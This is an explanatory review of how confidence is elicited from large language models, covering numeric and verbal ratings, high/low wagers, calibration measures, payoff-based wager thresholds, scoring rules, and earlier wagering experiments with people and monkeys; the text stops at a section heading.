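# Wagers and Numeric Confidence in Large Language Models: What High and Low Bets Capture and What They Lose

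## Confidence, accuracy and the ways of asking a model how sure it is

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it will answer almost any question, whether or not the answer is correct. People who rely on its answers want to know how likely they are to be correct, so researchers ask the model itself. They can ask for a percentage, a word such as "likely", or a high or low bet on the answer. The form of the request is called the *elicitation format*. Researchers want to measure the model's *credence*, written *p*, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct.

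A percentage and a bet both seem to measure a model's confidence, but they may not give the same information. No published study appears to have compared high/low wagers with numeric probabilities on the same questions with stated payoffs, so the comparison has to rely on similar experiments.

### One answer, four records

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates the idea with a subtraction. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, is asked "What is 952 – 55?" and correctly answers 897. An experimenter who does not know whether the answer is right can then try to find out how sure the model is.

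The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of four-choice questions, uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and a model guessing blindly should report 25. In the illustration by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 gives 61% confidence in its answer of 897, which is recorded as 61. *ConfidenceBench* treats refusals and replies without a readable number as random answers given with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are.

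A model can also be asked to choose from a list of words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and pairs each with a tenth of the probability scale. A model should choose "Likely", which covers 0.6 to 0.7, whether its credence is 0.61 or 0.69, so the label doesn't distinguish the two. To calculate anything, the researcher must then turn the word back into a number. Lin and colleagues used the midpoint of the interval behind each word, while Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried both numbers from a survey of 123 people and the model's own accuracy when it had used the phrase.

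In a bet, the experimenter keeps the model's answer, 897, and offers the model two stakes, such as one point or ten. The model wins the stake it chooses if the answer is correct and loses it if not. The experimenter records only whether the bet was high or low. How sure the model should be before betting high depends on the payoffs.

The experimenter can also let the model choose how much to bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and decided how much to risk on each prediction. The size of a bet can take many values, but researchers cannot convert it into a probability unless they also know how the model weighs possible gains against the risk to its bankroll.

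In the table, the 61 comes from the published illustration and the other replies are invented.

| Format | Reply about "897" | What the experimenter records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric confidence | 61 | A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 |
| Verbal confidence label | "Likely" | One label from a list | 10 with the list above |
| Binary wager | High | One of two stakes | 2 |
| Graded stake | 3,000 coins | An amount | As many as the range allows |

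The last column matters because later processing cannot add values that the model never gave. Recalibration adjusts a model's scores after the fact, but *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes that a score with four values still offers only four possible thresholds, however well someone adjusts it.

The methods also differ in timing. A model can give a number or a word for its confidence in the same reply as its answer, but a bet on an answer already given needs a second round. Tian and colleagues tested numeric confidence both ways and found that the results sometimes differed drastically. An experiment that compared percentages given in the same reply with bets placed in a second round would therefore mix the effect of the format with the effect of the delay.

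### Three meanings of "confidence"

Much of the confusion in this literature arises because "confidence" can refer to the token probability of the answer, the level of certainty the model reports, or a choice the model makes based on its certainty.

Token probability comes from the model's output distribution. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

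$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores, so researchers often correct for length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes that token probabilities are the only confidence signal available without asking the model for one. But they partly reflect wording rather than confidence in the claim. A model may be sure that the first US president was Washington and still divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings. A false claim can also get a high probability if its wording is predictable. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the one before.

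One technique avoids the problem of phrasing. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "True", which they call P(True). This is still a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of its wording.

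Reported confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "61" or "Likely". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it depends on both whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty and whether it puts that information into words accurately. A bad score doesn't show which of the two failed.

A model's choices, such as placing a high stake or declining to answer, can also indicate its confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), models first made a forced choice about visual contrast, then decided whether to commit to it or abstain. They were told to abstain unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. The models abstained mostly when the gap between their internal scores for the two answers was small, and the answers they abstained on were disproportionately wrong. The models never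 wrote a percentage, so a model's choices can match its internal signal without it reporting its confidence.

A wager expresses a model's confidence through a choice, while a percentage reports it directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model reports 75% confidence on every question and gets three quarters of them right. It is perfectly *calibrated*, because 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. But its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same number. The model lacks *discrimination*, the tendency to give correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large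 Language Models*, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination.

Real models come close to this. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6% of them correctly and reported 100% confidence in every answer. Its average confidence was only 6.4 points above its accuracy, but the reports gave no help in finding the errors. The reverse is also possible. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines a model with 80% accuracy that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is overconfident on average, but anyone could find its mistakes by looking for the answers with 60% confidence.

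A made-up set of ten answers shows how the standard measures work. Six answers are correct, with reported confidence of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 60%. Four are wrong, with reported confidence of 85%, 70%, 60% and 50%. The average confidence is 76.5% and the accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers in the bin, *n*:

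$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

If reports of 80 and above go in one bin and the rest in another, the upper bin holds six answers, with average confidence of 87.5% and accuracy of 83.3%, and the lower holds four, with 60% and 25%. The ECE is then 0.165. If each distinct number has its own bin, the ECE of the same ten answers is 0.255. Published ECE values also depend on such choices. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and average the absolute gaps, while Tian and colleagues describe a squared gap, so values from different papers are not strictly comparable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can also bring its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, which here would be 60%.

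**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each report *r* (as a fraction of 1) and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - y_i)^2$$

The ten answers score 0.207, and lower is better. Ten reports of 60% would score 0.24, so this measure does give some credit for telling right from wrong. It also rewards honesty, because a model with credence *p* that reports *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. However, the score mixes confidence with difficulty. A blind guesser on four-choice questions who always reports 25% gets 0.1875, the baseline in *ConfidenceBench*, and the model that is right three quarters of the time and always reports 75% gets the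 same score.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(r^{+} > r^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r^{+} = r^{-})$$

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 19 pairs and ties in two. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. Giving every answer the same confidence would produce 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence reports, so halving them all could ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

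A bet gives no number to average, so it is summarised by two proportions. The *hit rate* H is the share of correct answers that receive high confidence, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of incorrect answers that receive it. If the model bets high wherever it would have reported 80 or more, it bets high on five of its six correct answers and one of its four wrong ones, so H is 0.83 and F is 0.25. A cut-off of 60 would give an H of 1 and an F of 0.75, while a more cautious cut-off of 90 would give an H of 0.5 and an F of 0. The AUROC is the area under the curve produced by plotting H against F for every possible cut-off.

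Psychologists often also calculate meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), the skill at the underlying task that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs* that dividing meta-d′ by d′, the skill actually shown, gives a ratio of 1 when confidence uses all the information behind the answers. The calculation requires a task with two alternatives. Cacioli applied it to open-ended questions in an earlier version of his paper, but withdrew that analysis because such questions involve no two-way decision from which to compute d′.

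Tian and colleagues conclude that reported confidence is usually better calibrated than the probabilities behind a chat model's answers, while Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than reported confidence does. These findings can both be true because calibration and discrimination are different properties. The results of Tian and colleagues for Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, on the trivia set TriviaQA suggest how. Using the model's reported confidence instead of answer probabilities estimated from ten samples improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.074 to 0.049. It also lowered a measure of how accurate the answers become as the least confident ones are discarded, from 0.915 to 0.839. That measure depends on accuracy as well as discrimination, and the sampling method had the advantage of returning the most common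 of ten answers, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with confidence.

### Where the practice came from

The practice of asking models for their confidence developed between 2022 and 2024. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that P(True) separated good answers from bad ones, though it was poorly calibrated until the prompt included worked examples. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. In one version, the model wrote its confidence as a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. Early trials showed no major gain, and the researchers used a number read from an extra output layer instead.

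Lin and colleagues studied the confidence a model states in writing, which they called "verbalized probability". They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems, each labelled with the model's accuracy on problems of that type, and then tested it on different kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its written confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (the Brier score in percentage terms), against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, written confidence did worse than token probability, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4. Confidence stated in numbers and in words performed about equally well. Meaningless names for the confidence levels worked slightly better than words like "lowest", which suggests that the model relied more on a code learned in training than on the ordinary meanings of the words.

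Tian and colleagues asked models to state how likely their answers were to be correct, without training them to do so. They studied chat models that developers had tuned on human ratings, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's written probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its sampled answer probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the error remained large at 0.350.

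Xiong and colleagues tested the same approach across five models and eight datasets, with less encouraging results. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63, and the models mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%. Later work has studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence level. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public documentation for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

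## How payoffs turn confidence into a high or low wager

A percentage can record confidence on its own, but a bet is meaningful only with defined payoffs. If the payoffs differ, the same credence can lead to a high bet in one experiment and a low bet in another.

### The wager threshold

Suppose an agent has given an answer and has credence *p* that it is correct. Compared with the low stake, the high stake adds *G* to the gain if the answer is right and *L* to the loss if it is wrong. The average advantage of betting high is

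$$pG - (1-p)L = (G+L)\left(p - \frac{L}{G+L}\right)$$

An agent that cares only about expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability) bets high when this advantage is positive. That happens when *p* is above the *wager threshold*:

$$t = \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose an agent can stake 3 points or 1 point at even odds, so that it wins or loses the amount it stakes. The high stake adds 2 points to both the possible gain (*G*) and the possible loss (*L*), which makes the threshold *t* 0.5. The agent should therefore bet high whenever it thinks its answer is more likely right than wrong, whether it is 61% sure or 99% sure. Stakes of 10 points and 1 point give the same threshold, because *G* and *L* are always equal at even odds.

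To make the high bet require more confidence, an experimenter has to raise the penalty more than the prize. If the high stake wins 3 or loses 5, while the low stake still wins or loses 1, then *G* is 2, *L* is 4 and *t* is 0.67. The model that is 61% sure should now bet low.

By the first formula, a bad bet earns (*G* + *L*) times the distance between *p* and *t* less, on average, than the better bet would. Under the payoffs just described, a model with a credence of 0.61 that bets high anyway gives up 0.34 points on average, while one with a credence of 0.95 that bets low gives up 1.7. Close to the threshold, choosing correctly gains almost nothing, so bets there are likely to be erratic even if the agent understands the payoffs perfectly.

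If the low option is not to bet, its payoff is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this to design test questions with any confidence threshold the examiner wants. For a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the penalty at a threshold of 0.9 is 9 points. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67.

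The same calculation applies to decisions that people don't usually call bets. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who holds a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold and rents a banquet hall if it is above. Someone who knows the threshold can tell from the venue alone whether the forecast was above or below it.

### Caution and harsh penalties look the same

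So far the agent has treated a loss of one point as exactly as bad as a gain of one point is good. People often don't. Under *loss aversion*, a loss counts *k* times as much as a gain of the same size, with *k* above 1. The agent then bets high when *pG* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*)*L*, and the threshold becomes

$$t = \frac{kL}{G+kL}$$

With *k* = 2 and stakes of 3 and 1 at even odds, *t* is 4/6, or about 0.67. The asymmetric payoffs gave the same threshold for an agent with no loss aversion. The table lists these cases and some others.

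| Low stake (right / wrong) | High stake (right / wrong) | Weight on losses, *k* | Threshold, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| +1 / −1 | +10 / −10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| +1 / −1 | +3 / −5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| +1 / −1 | +3 / −5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| No bet | +1 / −3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The two agents with a threshold of 0.67 make the same choice at every credence, so no number of bets can show which one dislikes losses and which one faces a harsher penalty. The experimenter normally knows the payoffs but not *k*, so a low bet may come from a doubtful agent or from a confident one that strongly dislikes losses.

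Suppose the model's credences match the percentages it reported for the ten answers in the previous section. With a threshold of 0.5, it bets high on all six correct answers and three of the four wrong ones, assuming it bets low on the answer at 50%, where it is indifferent. With a threshold of 0.67, it bets high on five correct answers and two wrong ones. Raising the threshold lowers the hit rate from 1 to 0.83 and the false-alarm rate from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the model's credences are the same.

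Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, build this problem into a model of how people bet on what they have seen. In the model, the threshold, expressed as odds, is the extra loss divided by the extra gain, adjusted for how often the person is right. Each additional pound also matters less as the sums get larger, and this effect is stronger for gains than for losses. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the stake, which it does not at even odds with a constant *k* alone. As an invented example, suppose the value of a gain is the amount raised to the power 0.8, and the pain of a loss is twice the amount raised to the power 0.9. With a low stake of 50p, the threshold is 0.69 when the high stake is £1 and 0.72 when it is £10. Fleming and Dolan found the same kind of shift in people's bets while their perception stayed constant.

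One possible remedy is to offer the same agent many bets at different odds and see where it switches from high to low. In the 1920s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the odds a person will accept measure the strength of their belief. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone whose prices for "rain" and "no rain" do not add up to 1 can lose money to a shrewd opponent whether or not it rains.

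Ramsey saw that money bets measure belief imperfectly, since an extra pound means less to a rich person and some people simply like or dislike gambling. Changing the odds does not solve this problem. If an agent switches between the low and high wager when the extra loss is twice the extra gain, its credence is 0.67 if it weighs gains and losses equally and 0.8 if losses count double. A wager always depends on both credence and attitude to risk, so the experimenter has to assume one to calculate the other.

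### When the size of a stake reveals credence

If the agent can choose how much to bet, a larger stake may indicate more confidence, depending on how the agent values money.

At even odds, a stake of *s* has an expected gain of *s*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the agent's credence that it will win. Each extra coin staked adds the same expected gain, so an agent that maximises expected value should bet the maximum when *p* is above 0.5 and the minimum when *p* is below 0.5. An agent with a credence of 0.51 stakes as much as one with a credence of 0.99, so the graded stake gives no more information about confidence than a binary wager.

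This policy becomes much riskier when the agent has to bet repeatedly from the same funds. Someone who bets everything on ten answers in a row, each with a 90% chance of being correct, maximizes their expected wealth, at about 357 times the starting sum, but has a 65% chance of ending with nothing.

An agent that wants its capital to grow steadily values money differently. Let the value of wealth be its logarithm, so that doubling a fortune is worth the same at any size, and let *f* be the fraction of its capital that the agent bets. At even odds it chooses *f* to maximise

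$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The maximum comes where *p*/(1 + *f*) equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives

$$f = 2p-1$$

Under the Kelly rule, which John Kelly derived at Bell Labs in 1956, an agent offered an even-money bet stakes a fraction *f* = 2*p* − 1 of its capital, where *p* is its credence that its answer is correct. It bets nothing at a credence of 0.5, 22% of its capital at 0.61, half at 0.75 and 80% at 0.9. An experimenter who knows that the agent follows the rule can calculate its credence from its stake, using *p* = (1 + *f*)/2. Below 0.5 the best stake is zero, so the experimenter cannot distinguish a credence of 0.4 from one of 0.1 unless the agent can also bet against its answer.

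To infer an agent's credence from its bet, the experimenter has to know that the agent follows the Kelly rule. An agent with a relative risk aversion of 2 is more cautious than the Kelly bettor, whose logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. With a credence of 0.9, the more cautious agent should bet 50% of its capital instead of 80%. An experimenter who assumed the Kelly rule would conclude that the agent's credence was only 0.75.

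Converting a bet into a credence can give absurd results. In the previous section's invented example, the model bet 3,000 coins from a bankroll of 1,000,000, or 0.3%. The Kelly rule translates that into a credence of 50.15%, but the same model reported 61% when asked for a number. The two figures might contradict each other, but the model might also bet cautiously or not use the Kelly rule at all.

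### Paying for an honest probability

Economists and psychologists have developed ways to reward people for reporting a probability truthfully. One of them, the quadratic scoring rule, is the Brier score turned into a reward. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, an experiment on judging the direction of motion, used this version, where *r* is again the report and *y* the outcome:

$$\text{Points} = 100\,[1-(y-r)^2]$$

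Someone with a credence of 0.61 who reports 61% earns 84.8 points if right and 62.8 if wrong, or 76.2 on average. Claiming 100% lowers the average to 61 points, and hedging at 50% lowers it to 75. Reporting *r* when one's credence is *p* lowers the average by 100(*r* − *p*)² points, so small exaggerations lose little. Reporting 70% here would lower it by 0.8 points. The participants earned £1 for every 15,000 points, so that exaggeration would have cost them about a two-hundredth of a penny.

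The rule can also be presented as a set of bets. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, gave participants a lettered menu of payments that did not mention probabilities. Option A paid 10 euro cents for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Option K paid 7.5 cents either way, which is the best choice for someone who is 50% sure and wants the highest expected income. From A to K, the payment for a correct answer fell and the payment for a wrong one rose.

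On this menu, K is safe and A is a gamble, so a cautious person will move towards K even when they are fairly confident. If someone's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, for example, and their credence is 0.9, they do best by choosing the payments meant for a credence of about 0.83. The quadratic rule rewards people who maximise expected income for reporting their true credence, but other people's choices under it, like their wagers, also depend on their attitude to risk.

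#### The matching-probability method

The matching-probability method avoids this by having people compare their answer with a lottery whose odds they know. It is a version of a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 for measuring utility. Here is how it would work for the answer 897, with a credence of 0.61 and a prize of €10:

1. The agent receives a ticket that pays €10 if 897 is correct and nothing otherwise.
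2. It states the lowest chance of winning at which it would swap this ticket for an ordinary lottery ticket with the same prize. Call this number *r*. An honest agent says 61%.
3. The experimenter draws a number *q* at random between 0% and 100%.
4. If *q* is below *r*, the agent keeps its own ticket and wins if 897 is correct. Otherwise it gets a lottery ticket with a *q* chance of winning, and a second random draw settles whether it wins.

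An honest agent that thinks its ticket has a 61% chance of winning keeps it if the draw is 40% and swaps it for an 80% one if the draw is 80%. If the agent instead reports 90%, a draw of 75% leaves it with its 61% ticket when it could have had a 75% one. If it reports 30%, a draw of 45% makes it swap its 61% ticket for a 45% one. Misreporting changes the result only when it makes the agent worse off.

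Averaged over all draws, the chance of winning is

$$rp + \frac{1-r^2}{2}$$

which is highest when *r* equals *p*. The honest report gives a 68.6% chance of the prize, against 64.4% for saying 90% and 63.8% for saying 30%. *Metacognition about the past and future* used a version in which participants won or lost one point, and there the expected reward is 2*rp* − *r*², which also peaks at the truth.

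The agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice because there are only two possible outcomes, winning the prize or not winning it. However much it dislikes losing, it should prefer the better chance of winning. The *binarized* scoring rule relies on the same reasoning. It uses the quadratic penalty to set the chance of a fixed loss instead of the size of the loss. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants began with $10 and lost $5 if the squared error of their estimate was larger than a random number.

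The matching method still requires people to treat a 61% chance of being right like a 61% chance of winning a lottery. Someone who distrusts vague odds might prefer the lottery even if it offered only 60%. The range of the random draw also matters. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* drew numbers between 50% and 100%, which suits a choice between two options because a guess is right half the time. On a four-choice question, a guesser has a credence of 25%, and with that range any report of 50% or less would leave them equally well off.

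The complexity of a payoff rule may cause more trouble in practice than any of this. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) avoided the binarized rule because complicated methods can bias people's reports even if they reward truthful answers in theory. They paid $3 for an estimate within three percentage points of the right value. They then measured confidence in that estimate by asking at what odds people would prefer a lottery for the same $3.

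#### When payment for confidence spoils the answer

Paying people for honest confidence reports can also give them a reason to choose a wrong answer on purpose. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, describe a person who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question but is sure that one option is wrong. Suppose their best guess has a 40% chance of being correct, a correct answer earns 50 points and the quadratic rule above rewards their confidence report. Giving their best guess and reporting 40% confidence earns an average of 20 points for the answer and 76 for the report, a total of 96. Choosing the option they know is wrong and reporting 0% confidence earns 100 points for certain.

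The matching method does not create this temptation for questions that pay a fixed sum for a correct answer, because its expected reward rises with the chance of being right. In the example, the best guess gives a 58% chance of the matching prize and the wrong option gives 50%. An ordinary high/low bet also avoids the temptation, since both stakes pay more when the answer is correct. Pęski and Stewart recommend methods of this kind because the experimenter can then honestly tell people to give their best answer and report their true confidence. They cite Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, who found that people reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when given a description of the payments.

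### What a payoff means to a language model

A language model told "+3 if correct, −5 if wrong" usually receives nothing for betting well, whereas a person in a laboratory can earn more money. The stated payoffs are part of the model's instructions, and it is an open question whether the model treats them as anything like a reward.

Promising a model payment appears to do little by itself to change its accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums, small Sudokus and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. The paper suggests that a model has no effort to adjust, since each query triggers a fixed computational process.

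Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give reason to doubt that explanation, at least for open-ended writing. They had seven models translate from Chinese and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports. A panel of other models judged the results. Adding a plea to perform well improved the work in 76.8% of the comparisons that were not ties, so the models could do better than they did by default. But promising that a winning entry would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, instead of one it had ranked low, produced the better work only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

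Neither experiment measured bets. A bonus for good work is added to a task, but the payoffs of a bet are part of the task, because a model needs to consider them to choose a stake sensibly. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" had no effect in the four tasks where it tested them, whereas incentives built into the payoffs of bargaining and committee tasks changed what models did. A model might therefore use a payoff table as it would use the numbers in a word problem, without wanting the points.

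A model may still not follow the payoff table as the threshold formula requires. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves *L*/(*G* + *L*) unchanged, so a model that maximises expected points should place the same bets. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested a similar prediction with five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Changing only the payoff scale substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect also depended on the prompt's language.

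*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently models' economic choices fit a single set of preferences. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's consistency score for choices about risk by only 0.004, but multiplying the stakes by 10 to 1,000 made the choices of Alibaba's Qwen substantially less consistent. These results are a good reason to repeat any wagering experiment with larger and smaller stakes before inferring credences from it, although the choices tested were not wagers on answers.

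Payoffs can have real consequences for a model during training, when rewards change its parameters and so its later behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, after earlier attempts had failed to make a model distinguish between targets. Without such training, only the wording of the prompt can make a model take payoffs into account.

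The wording of a wager can change what the model has to work out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states both the threshold and the penalty in its prompt, so a model can comply by comparing its credence with the threshold, without using the payoffs. If a prompt gives only the payoffs, the model must also calculate the threshold. If it then bets badly, the cause may be its arithmetic, how it weighs losses, or its credence.

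Some prompts tell a model to reply "BET" or "NO_BET" without saying what it can win or lose, so the model has to supply its own confidence threshold for betting. A model that bets on nine answers out of ten may be very confident in its answers, or it may have assumed that a lost bet carries no penalty. The experimenter can still check whether the model bets more often on correct answers than on wrong ones. But "BET" means only that the model's credence was above an unstated threshold, which may change from one question to the next.

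## What experiments with people and animals found about wagering

Psychologists used bets to measure confidence in people and animals well before researchers tried them on language models. Some of their experiments changed the stakes while keeping the task the same, and others compared bets with ratings.

### Why researchers replaced ratings with bets

Confidence ratings go back to the late nineteenth century. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe an experiment in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow felt two slightly different pressures on a finger, said which was stronger and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. When they chose 0, they were still right well over half the time. Either they knew something without being aware of it, or they used 0 for hunches that felt too faint to report.

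In *post-decision wagering*, a person makes a decision and then bets money on whether it is correct (Persaud, 2009, *Post-decision wagering*). The method assumes that someone who knows the decision is correct will bet high. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, give two reasons for using bets instead of confidence ratings. People have little incentive to reveal their true confidence in a rating, and animals cannot follow instructions about how to rate it.

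Other animal experiments let the animal skip a difficult trial. A skipped trial has no answer to score, so the experimenter can't check whether the animal was right to skip it. When the animal bets after answering, the experimenter has both an answer and a bet for every trial.

### Monkeys that bet tokens

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. In the new task, a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine pictures. Before learning whether its answer was right, the monkey chose between two icons. The high-risk icon won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one, while the low-risk icon always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food. They chose the high-risk icon more often after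 correct answers than after wrong ones.

By the threshold formula, a monkey that wants as many tokens as possible should take the high risk only when its credence is above 0.67. A monkey that has forgotten the pictures has an 11% chance of guessing the right one out of nine, so the low-risk icon is clearly the better choice.

Some researchers argue that animals in such experiments have simply learned which responses earn food in which situations. The monkeys' betting carried over from perception to a memory task on which they had not learned to bet, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports an experiment in which people did a version of the monkeys' gambling task. It points out that the task measures how accurate strategic choices are, while an explicit confidence judgment measures how accurately people can report on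 themselves.

Monkeys may also differ from people in their attitudes to risk. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, note that macaques strongly prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value. They suspect the experiments cause this preference, because the stakes are tiny, the gambles follow one another quickly and the animals learn the odds by experience. But Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, used larger rewards and fewer trials, and their monkeys still preferred the risky option unless the safe one was worth more on average. A monkey that likes risk will start betting high at a credence below 0.67. Its bets can still separate right answers from wrong ones, but if it bets high more often than a person, it is not necessarily more confident.

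In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, four monkeys wagered time rather than tokens by waiting for a possible reward. How long they waited predicted whether they had answered correctly, in both perception and memory tasks. *Young Children Bet on Their Numerical Skills* reports that the bets of children as young as five tracked their judgments about numbers.

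### Blindsight, letter strings and decks of cards

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, used bets to look for knowledge that people have without being aware of it. They reasoned that if someone answers better than chance but does not bet more on correct answers than on wrong ones, the person does not know which answers are correct.

One participant, known as GY, had blindsight. People with this condition have brain damage and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet often guess correctly what is there. GY bet high after 48% of his correct answers about stimuli in his blind field. Persaud and colleagues took this as evidence that he was unaware of the stimuli, since betting at random would give 50%.

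In a second task, people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They bet £1 or £2 on each judgment. Their answers were 8 percentage points more accurate when they bet high than when they bet low, but they still did better than chance when they bet low. The bets therefore reflected only part of what they knew.

The third was the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from several decks and learn over time which ones are profitable. Players started choosing the good decks before they started betting high on them. Koch's *Betting on Consciousness* describes a variant in which experimenters asked players every tenth trial what they knew about the game. The delay between choosing good decks and betting high on them then disappeared, apparently because answering the questions made players more aware of what they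 knew. Koch considers it an advantage of bets that they disturb awareness less than questions do. An experimenter who asks for both a rating and a bet may also change the second answer by asking for the first.

Seth (2008), in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, disputed the claim that bets measure awareness directly. He argued that a bet expresses a judgment about how reliable a perception or decision was, not the experience itself. The objection is serious for someone studying consciousness, but much less so for someone who only wants to know how likely a person thinks an answer is to be correct.

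### Why people bet low on answers they half know

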